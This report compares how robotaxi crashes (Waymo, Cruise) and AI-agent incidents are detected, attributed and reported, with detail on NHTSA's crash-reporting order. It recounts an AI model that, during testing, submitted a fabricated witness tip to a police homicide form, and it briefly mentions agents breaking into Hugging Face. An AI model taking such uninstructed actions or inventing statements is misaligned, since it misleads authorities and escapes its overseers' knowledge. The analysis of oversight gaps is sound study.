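# Observable robotaxi crashes and diffuse, delayed harms from AI agents

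## What it means to learn from incidents

Incident reporting means recording harmful events, looking for their causes and changing whatever produced them. Aviation, healthcare, manufacturing and food safety all use it. According to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an explainer from a policy centre at Georgetown University, the reports help investigators find root causes, spot trends and prevent repeat failures. An incident is an event in which a system's behaviour caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

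Governments and companies now apply this method to two quite different kinds of AI system, robotaxis and AI agents. A robotaxi is a passenger vehicle that carries paying riders with no human driver on board. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving at least under defined conditions, replaces the driver. An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages, buying things or running code.

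Testing before release will not catch every failure in robotaxis or AI agents. For general-purpose AI, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) bases this claim on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems become inevitable over time. Models can also show unexpected abilities after release. If that is right, much safety work has to happen after something goes wrong, and it can start only once someone notices.

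### Santa Monica and Philadelphia

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. No one was in the car. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and hurried into the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

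Many people knew about the collision immediately. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and cameras on the school and the car recorded it. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911. Police told Fox News that they responded at about 8:31 (*Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*, 2026). Fire department staff examined the girl with her parent present.

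Waymo reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the same day. On 28 January, it filed the formal report required by a standing federal order on automated-driving crashes and published its own account. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of its defect investigations, that day (NHTSA, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board began a separate inquiry, with Waymo and the Santa Monica police as parties, and published preliminary findings on 3 March.

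The accounts differ in some details. The Santa Monica Daily Press's *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* put the crash at 7:40 a.m., and the police initially reported no injuries, while Waymo reported minor ones. But several parties kept their own records, so an outsider can spot these discrepancies and resolve at least the one about the time.

The Philadelphia case began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page that collected tips about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form. Its message began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and the model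 claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields blank, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, although they did forbid logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive.

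The police website's filter flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the officers who review tips. For the next ten weeks, neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it. In July, Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts, the saved records of its models' actions during tests. According to the passage of its report reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the review started with cybersecurity tests, moved on to tests in which the models were deliberately given internet access, and only then turned to milder cases. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October, day 81, and met them the next day. Both sides went public on 9 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide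 tip to* (2026).

The police have their own copy of the submission and its time stamp. The public has only Anthropic's account of everything else, including why the model was on the page and what its instructions were.

### The learning loop

Making a system safer after a harmful event takes a loop of steps: detecting the event, attributing it to a system, reporting it, analyzing it, fixing the system, and checking that the fix worked. Each step depends on the output of the one before it, so a failure at an early step prevents all the later ones.

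Whether an event counts as an incident depends on how someone has defined the term. A car hitting a child is plainly an incident, but the tip is harder to classify because the model broke no written instruction. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary US guidance from October 2026 that defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. One could argue either way about whether this covers a form submission that nobody had thought to prohibit.

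Detecting a failure requires a trace of the event and a person or monitor able to recognise the trace as a sign of failure. The Philadelphia spam filter received the whole message and classified it as spam. That blocked the harm, but it probably also removed the police department's best chance of noticing that something odd had happened, since no detective ever read the message.

Attribution means connecting a recognised event to a particular system. This is usually trivial for a road crash, because the vehicle is at the scene, but online it can require a separate investigation. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, the announcement left open whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on its models were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena recount in a commentary first published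 by Lawfare.

Only someone who knows both what happened and which system did it can report an incident. Several people could have reported the one in Santa Monica, and federal rules required Waymo to, but only Anthropic could have reported the one in Philadelphia. The number of people able to report an incident affects both the speed and the honesty of reports, because a company has less room to slant its account when it knows others have the evidence. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) notes that regulators found discrepancies in General Motors' reporting of an accident involving its Cruise robotaxi, which contributed to the company's decision to close the project.

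Finding the cause of an incident takes far more evidence than the incident report contains. For agents, Hoefer describes guidance for developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and carry out a root-cause analysis. Even with good video, the cause may stay in dispute. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, more than twice the speed at which the robotaxi hit her. That comparison, as the company describes it, concerns the moments after she came into view. NHTSA wants to know whether the vehicle showed appropriate caution before then, near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. By the NTSB's measurements, it was doing 17 mph in a 25-mph stretch, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. What needs fixing depends on whether a careful driver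 would already have slowed down beside a queue of parents' cars. If so, Waymo's figure compares the robotaxi with the wrong driver.

A problem can be fixed only if somebody has the power to change its cause. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the test process that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and switched off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. These measures address Anthropic's own tests, but they do not show whether the same model would invent a witness statement on a customer's behalf.

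The last step, checking the fix, again depends on detecting failures. Waymo said that by November 2025 it had finished updating its whole fleet to stop its cars passing school buses that were loading children. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations on record had happened after that date (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA could question the fix because other people were still watching the cars, including a school district in Austin, Texas, that kept reporting violations. When only the operator is watching, a year without detected failures is weak evidence that a fix worked, because the operator's monitoring may have missed them.

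### What decides whether an event enters the loop

Visibility to outsiders and delay are two of the four properties that largely determine whether an event gets reported. Visibility to outsiders is how easily people who don't work for the operator can perceive the event without the operator's help. Delay is how long it takes anyone to recognise the event as a failure, which depends on how soon the effects show and how often somebody checks. The Santa Monica crash was about as visible and as quickly recognised as an event can be, because the street was full of parents and the failure left a child on the ground.

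Concentration of harm describes how damage is distributed across victims. Suppose an AI agent with access to a payment system wrongly takes $10,000 from one customer. She will complain as soon as she opens her bank statement. Now suppose it takes one dollar from each of 10,000 customers. The total loss is the same, but most of them will not notice, and those who do may not think a dollar is worth a phone call. This diffuse harm can go undetected even when every victim has the evidence. It is even harder to detect when the victims are customers of several companies, because no single company's complaint file shows the pattern.

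Traceability is the degree to which the evidence lets someone connect an effect to the system that caused it, and to the particular version and run of that system. It can differ completely between investigators. The police had the Philadelphia tip only as an anonymous message with blank contact fields, and its wording gave no sign that a machine had written it, let alone which company was involved. Anthropic could trace the tip almost perfectly once reviewers opened the right transcript, which contained the model's name, its instructions and the exact text it had sent. But Anthropic had no particular reason to look at that transcript, while the police had a reason to investigate and almost no evidence.

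An event can have some of these properties without the others. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in could see it but could not say publicly whose agents were behind it. Poor visibility and long delay keep an event from being detected. Diffuse harm often goes undetected too, or goes unreported because whoever notices it decides it is too small. Low traceability hinders attribution and then analysis, since investigators may know whose system failed and still lack the records to explain why.

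### Three clocks

Hoefer remarks that the Philadelphia episode involves at least three clocks. One starts when the event occurs, one when somebody discovers it, and one when somebody reports it to the people affected or to an authority. Separating them makes it easier to see how long each stage took. The detection delay runs from occurrence to discovery. The disclosure delay runs from occurrence until the public is told, which may be after a report to the authorities.

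| | Santa Monica collision | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 23 January 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| Discovery | the same minute | day 72 |
| Report to an authority | the same day | day 81 |
| Public disclosure | day 5 | day 83 |

Waymo told Semafor that it had also given the details to a local journalist on the day of the crash, so five days is how long the news took to reach the wider public.

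Anthropic's disclosure delay was 78 days longer than Waymo's, almost entirely because Anthropic took longer to discover the incident. Once the companies knew what had happened, Waymo took five days to go public and Anthropic took eleven. The police understandably combined the two stages when they complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting", but late detection and late reporting need different remedies. A rule requiring Anthropic to report on the day of discovery would have saved nine days out of 81. Saving the other 72 would have required reading the transcripts earlier. Anthropic's staff first looked for incidents as serious as the computer break-ins it had disclosed over the summer, which was a sensible use of limited attention but delayed the discovery of milder cases.

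Late discovery is a general complaint about AI systems. The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, an expert discussion of serious AI incidents, lists "Incidents are detected too late" among the findings. Measured delays understate the problem because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

### A difference of degree

These two events are too extreme a pair to support a general rule. They differ in more than visibility. One involved a vehicle in commercial service and a hurt child, while the other involved a test and a message that no investigator read, and people search harder for serious harm than for trivial harm. The police might have started asking questions in July if a detective had spent a day pursuing the false witness.

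Agents can also fail in ways that are easy to notice. The Hugging Face attack was discovered when the victim detected a significant breach of its own systems, and it became public within days. If an agent deletes a company's working database in the middle of the day, people will notice.

Road failures can also be hard to notice. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, and its software sent a query to a remote assistance worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash followed, and according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus, so a bystander would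 have had little reason to single out the robotaxi. Investigators can reconstruct the exchange because the bus had cameras on its stop arms and the school district reported what they showed. A robotaxi that passes a bus without cameras, or brakes a moment too late and misses a child by a foot, may leave no record outside the company's logs.

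## Who sees a robotaxi fail: bystanders, passengers and cameras

Robotaxis make mistakes on public roads, among people who do not work for the operator. Most of these people notice nothing, but a few are hurt, find a driverless car blocking their way, or film something odd through a window, and their reports can have large consequences. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents in which, according to the company, its cars hit nothing and injured no one.

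### Channels that bypass the company

Injured people have the most reason to complain. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* describes a woman who was severely injured in a bicycle crash in San Francisco and sued Waymo in June 2025. She claimed that one of its cars had pulled over in a no-stopping zone next to a bike lane and that a passenger had opened a door into her path. A victim can testify to the place, the time and the injury, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that bystanders can't get. But a victim cannot know firsthand what the car's sensors picked up or whether its door-warning system worked, and a near miss causes no injury to sue over.

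Other drivers see the manoeuvre from outside, and sometimes their dashcams record it. Many dashcams face forward and record over old footage unless the owner saves it, so owners tend to keep only what they found strange. Drivers who make the same mistake as the robotaxi, as five did at the school bus in Austin, are unlikely to save anything.

Fixed cameras record whatever passes, whether or not anyone finds it strange, so they are the best of these sources for unremarkable failures. But each camera covers only one spot, and someone has to review the footage, as the Austin school district did.

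Passengers sit through the whole failure and can describe how it felt. They can also film the road ahead, and their accounts are easier to check because the operator has a record of their trip. But often no passenger is aboard. The robotaxi that floodwater swept away in San Antonio was empty, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, and so was the one that hit the girl in Santa Monica.

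Police reports include times and places, and they carry more weight with a regulator than a clip on social media. But officers can only record what happens near them. Waymo's run without school-bus citations, for instance, covers only the buses that an officer or a camera was watching. Firefighters see robotaxis in fewer situations, mainly emergencies, but the same crews go out night after night and can recognise a pattern. Baron reports that emergency officials in San Francisco grew angry as robotaxis repeatedly blocked their vehicles. Fire crews can see that a car is in the way but seldom learn why.

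These observations often reach a regulator through the press. NHTSA told Waymo that it had opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from the recall that followed, begins its chronology with an event on 22 September 2025 that Waymo's field monitoring had identified.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. One of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

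Those dates and counts come from the chronology Waymo supplied for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its response to closures. It imposed restrictions again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to recall 3,871 vehicles. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and Waymo issued this one without taking any cars back to a garage.

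Outsiders had seen some of these failures. In May, a couple's robotaxi sped through a construction zone in San Francisco with police behind it. One of the passengers, Elliot Slade, said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that he saw the signs and lights, felt the car accelerate, and told his fiancée that they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. People also shared footage of some of the robotaxis that entered construction zones that spring, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026).

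Waymo's chronology in the recall report does not mention the police pursuit or frightened passengers in Slade's account. Slade saw only one car fail and had no way of knowing that the company had counted 13 entries on three separate days in two states. Only Waymo could see that several cars were failing in the same way. When the June recall became public, Engadget wrote that it was not known whether any incident had prompted it. Waymo told Engadget that it had notified state and federal regulators itself.

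In the first version of its recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements without giving a date. In an amended version of 2 July, it said it had begun updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one.

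It did not solve the problem, and Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The incident that people remember happened a day later on Interstate 280, during a traffic break, not in a construction zone. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane, holding back the traffic behind it so that crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. A Waymo car caught behind one tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving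 in front of the car to slow it down. The footage spread widely on social media.

Waymo changed its software on the same day so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more robotaxis drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed off with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The public learned of the ban on 17 November.

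The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people and equipment were present. It added that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective work in the spring. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, but the lack of collisions was weak evidence of safety while the cars kept entering these zones, and waiting for a collision would have meant waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

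The video's contribution is less clear. The car had tried to pass state Highway Patrol officers, so the DMV hardly needed social media to learn of the incident. The hazard finding also concerned construction zones, which do not appear in the clip. The clip probably did more to help the public understand the ban than to support the legal case, which depended on a count of repeated incidents.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no finished repair for that defect and kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and it followed a crash that outsiders saw at close range. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an aggregator's summary of the filing, dates that crash to 8 May. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled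 it to, but then cross traffic blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports the obstructed view, and says that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

If the May date is right, 195 days passed between a collision in front of police officers and the recall that explained it. The closed-lane entries of early November led to a ban within a week, though they involved no collision. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle officers' signals. But the people at the junction could not have shortened it much. They could report that a robotaxi had disobeyed an officer, but only the car's records could establish that it had obeyed him, lost sight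 of him and then moved off.

### The Cruise collision

In a San Francisco crash on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi company knew more than the witnesses did. At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at Fifth and Market streets and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Bystanders saw the robotaxi hit her, and firefighters freed her from under it.

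The robotaxi had moved again before they arrived. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled over out of traffic as programmed, driving about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph with the woman beneath it. Witnesses described a hit-and-run in which a driverless car happened to be in the next lane. The dragging made the crash a failure of the driverless car as well, and the clear evidence for that was in the video from Cruise's own cameras.

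More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate its conduct. The company's public statement left it out, and the video it showed journalists ended before the dragging. In meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording.

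The DMV learned of the second movement when another government agency mentioned it. The omission was exposed because Cruise had to account for the same crash to several public bodies, and those bodies talked to each other. The DMV asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

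Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country that week and recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In a report published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. Federal authorities took a harder view of the written reports, which had also omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with prosecutors, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

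Cruise could not have concealed the crash itself, because the injured woman, firefighters and onlookers in the middle of the city all knew about it. But it could still give an incomplete account of what happened, and for a while that worked.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, holding up the traffic behind them. People posted videos of the stopped cars all evening. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

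The failure was easy to see, but the videos gave a poor idea of its cause. A bystander watching a robotaxi sit at a dead traffic light could reasonably conclude that its software had no rule for one. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm what they see. So many cars asked at once that the requests piled up and the cars waited. That is a staffing and design problem, which a rule for dark signals would not have solved. Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble. The company had an interest in this account and bystanders could not check it, but they also weren't filming the cars that got through.

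### Biases in the footage

The closed-lane videos can mislead about cause in the same way. A car speeding between traffic cones looks reckless, and some reporting would encourage that reading. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions claims that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive. Waymo's chronology instead attributes the Bay Area entries to the software putting too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These two faults need different repairs, but a video of the car passing the cones would look much the same for both.

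Location and time of day affect what gets filmed. If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane on Route 101 at a busy hour, commuters with phones are there to see it. On an empty ramp at three in the morning, the only witness may be a road worker busy with other work. Footage of ordinary errors is scarce too, because hardly anybody uploads a clip of a car following slightly too closely, although that may well be the more common danger. The most widely shared clips tend to show an absurd situation or a sympathetic victim. SlashGear lists a Waymo that drove through the middle of a police standoff, and another that ran over a dog, which later had to be put down. Such cases deserve attention, but they get more of it than their frequency alone would justify.

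The largest gap in what bystanders can report is how often robotaxis fail. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how much driving could have produced the failure, and no bystander knows that. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone judging by the number of videos would have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

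Even an accurate count of the freeway entries can't show how well Waymo's fix worked. Waymo's total was 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the spring, and without the number of freeway miles in each period, we can't tell whether the risk per mile fell by half or rose. The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software can make the same error at the same closure, so the 24 entries may amount to only a handful of independent failures.

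The number of failures that no outsider noticed is also unknown. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks what other incidents Waymo has handled with a quick software change, without a big news story or a recall. He also asks whether the company reports those quick fixes to NHTSA. Bystanders cannot answer either question because they see only the failures that happen in front of them.

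## The federal order that makes companies report automated-driving crashes

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required companies to report certain crashes of their automated vehicles, even if no one else noticed them. NHTSA sends the order to particular companies under its authority to investigate safety defects. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, describes the resulting database as the only national collection of crashes involving self-driving vehicles.

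### What triggers a report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, requires crash reports only from the companies on an attached list, not from car owners. The list had 106 names in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include carmakers such as Ford, parts suppliers such as Bosch and developers of driving software such as Aurora.

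The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watching the road. A listed company that learns of an event on a public road must first decide whether it was a crash. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle does not have to touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a third car, an allegation that the robotaxi contributed is enough for the event to count.

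The company then checks whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the system did not engage. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between software and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether the software is in control. The window also keeps a crash in the data when the software disengages a second before impact. For a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the answer is usually clear.

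The outcome of the crash determines the deadline.

| Outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 days | 5 days |
| Anyone taken to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed away | 5 days | no report on this ground |
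| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | no report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the next month | no report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | no report | no report |

The five days are calendar days, counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. The deadline applies whenever the car hits a pedestrian, however slight the injury, so it applied to the Santa Monica collision, in which a Waymo car hit a girl. Waymo filed its report on the fifth day.

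Apart from that rule, how soon a company must report an injury depends on whether someone went to hospital. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A robotaxi stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way along a one-way street, and the truck's trailer scraped it as the truck turned. The passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, so the crash went on the five-day track. A month earlier, also in Atlanta, a car ran into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Its passenger alleged a moderate injury but did not go to hospital, and Waymo filed the crash as a monthly report, according to The Machine Record.

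In the September crash, another car hit the robotaxi while it was stationary, so Waymo had to report the crash only because the repairs would probably cost more than $1,000. If the damage had been below that threshold, Waymo could lawfully have left the crash unreported, even though a passenger claimed a moderate injury. NHTSA wrote in 2026 that crashes of this type remain reportable when there is an injury, but under the text of the order an injury counts only if it leads to a trip to hospital.

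### What a report contains

NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours of staff time, one from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. The form covers the vehicle, the road surface, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand and whether the police investigated. The company also has to describe the crash in writing and state whether the car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions its software is supposed to handle.

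A company that lacks some of this information by the deadline files what it has. If it later receives new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury, it must update a five-day report by the middle of the following month, but it does not have to seek that information out. Tech Newsday's *Crash data puts Tesla robotaxis under the microscope* describes a crash that a company first reported as property damage and later as having put someone in hospital.

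Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its design domain, and the narrative. In the narrative, they must bracket the exact words they want withheld. NHTSA keeps those words secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim. The agency also removes personal information, the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. It publishes the rest every month in downloadable files on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page.

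Tech Newsday reported in April 2026 that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, let the public read their crash narratives, while Tesla withheld its own as confidential business information. Without Waymo's narrative of the October crash in Atlanta, a reader could still learn that the robotaxi had stopped, but not that the truck was driving the wrong way. The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2026) argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law on business secrets, and promised to keep reviewing what it could release.

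### From 2021 to the 2026 renewal

Before 2021, NHTSA collected some crash information under rules for early warning of defects. Those reports were quarterly, did not identify cars with automation, and included a death only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect. Companies that merely operated automated vehicles did not have to file, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

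NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021 (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. NHTSA needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal demands for information. OMB granted a six-month emergency approval on 30 June, one day after the request (NHTSA, 2021). An amendment that August moved the reports to a web form, and a second version of the order took effect in May 2023.

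The third amendment, which NHTSA signed in April 2025 and put into force on 16 June, made larger changes. It replaced the one-day deadline with the five-day one and ended the requirement to file a monthly report even when there was nothing to report. It also added the $1,000 threshold. Previously, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small. Crashes involving Level 2 systems no longer had to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, and one company could usually report a crash on behalf of all those involved.

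NHTSA defended the slower deadline by pointing out that its own follow-up often took several days to begin, while companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. It added that most companies contact the agency directly after a notable crash, as Waymo did on the day of the Santa Monica collision. That argument is reasonable for serious crashes that everyone knows about, but it depends on companies choosing to call, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so. The loss of minor crash reports is harder to evaluate. NHTSA says it has reviewed thousands of reports and found fender benders less useful for identifying defects, but a series of similar minor crashes can be an early sign of a software fault.

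OMB's 2023 approval was for three years, so in March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the collection. It received 14, most of them favourable, and decided in May to keep the order as it stood. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, opposed continuing the order in its current form, mainly because of the burden of complying. NHTSA estimates this burden at 19,208 hours a year, worth about $2.4 million, but includes only the time companies spend on the reports they file. Carmakers must also examine every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Under the older early-warning rules alone, the industry submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. The alliance expects the screening work to grow because about half of new vehicles were available with Level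 2 steering assistance by the 2025 model year. It argued that a scheme covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking.

The alliance wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, exclude minor damage, cut the 30-second window to five seconds in line with European practice, and count business days instead of calendar days. NHTSA refused, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and that a different window might make new data hard to compare with old. The alliance has a fair point about cost, since the official estimate leaves out most of the sorting. Its case for dropping Level 2 is weaker, because the complaints and defect claims it offers as substitutes are the sources that NHTSA found too slow and too vague before 2021.

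### Why silence is risky

The order works for robotaxis partly because a crash is easy to define. NHTSA says it made the definition "broad and objective" so that companies would make few judgment calls. A robotaxi's cameras and other sensors usually record an impact even when the driving software misclassifies it, as Cruise's software did in 2023.

Outsiders can supply the same information. A company must report a crash it hears of from any source, including a news story, a passenger's complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. NHTSA checks company filings against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, and anyone who witnesses a safety problem can contact the agency. If a company leaves out a crash, someone else may therefore reveal it, and the company could then face a civil action and fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about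 $139 million for a related series of violations.

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its reports. That is about 1% of the current maximum penalty, or 54 days of fines for a single violation at the maximum daily rate. The suspension of its California permits hurt the company far more. But the penalty established that an incomplete report can violate the order even when the crash is already widely known.

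In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Many of the reports had arrived in a single batch, and most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA could detect the delay by comparing the crash date in each report with the date the report arrived. If a company never reports a crash, NHTSA has no dates to compare and has to learn of the crash from someone else.

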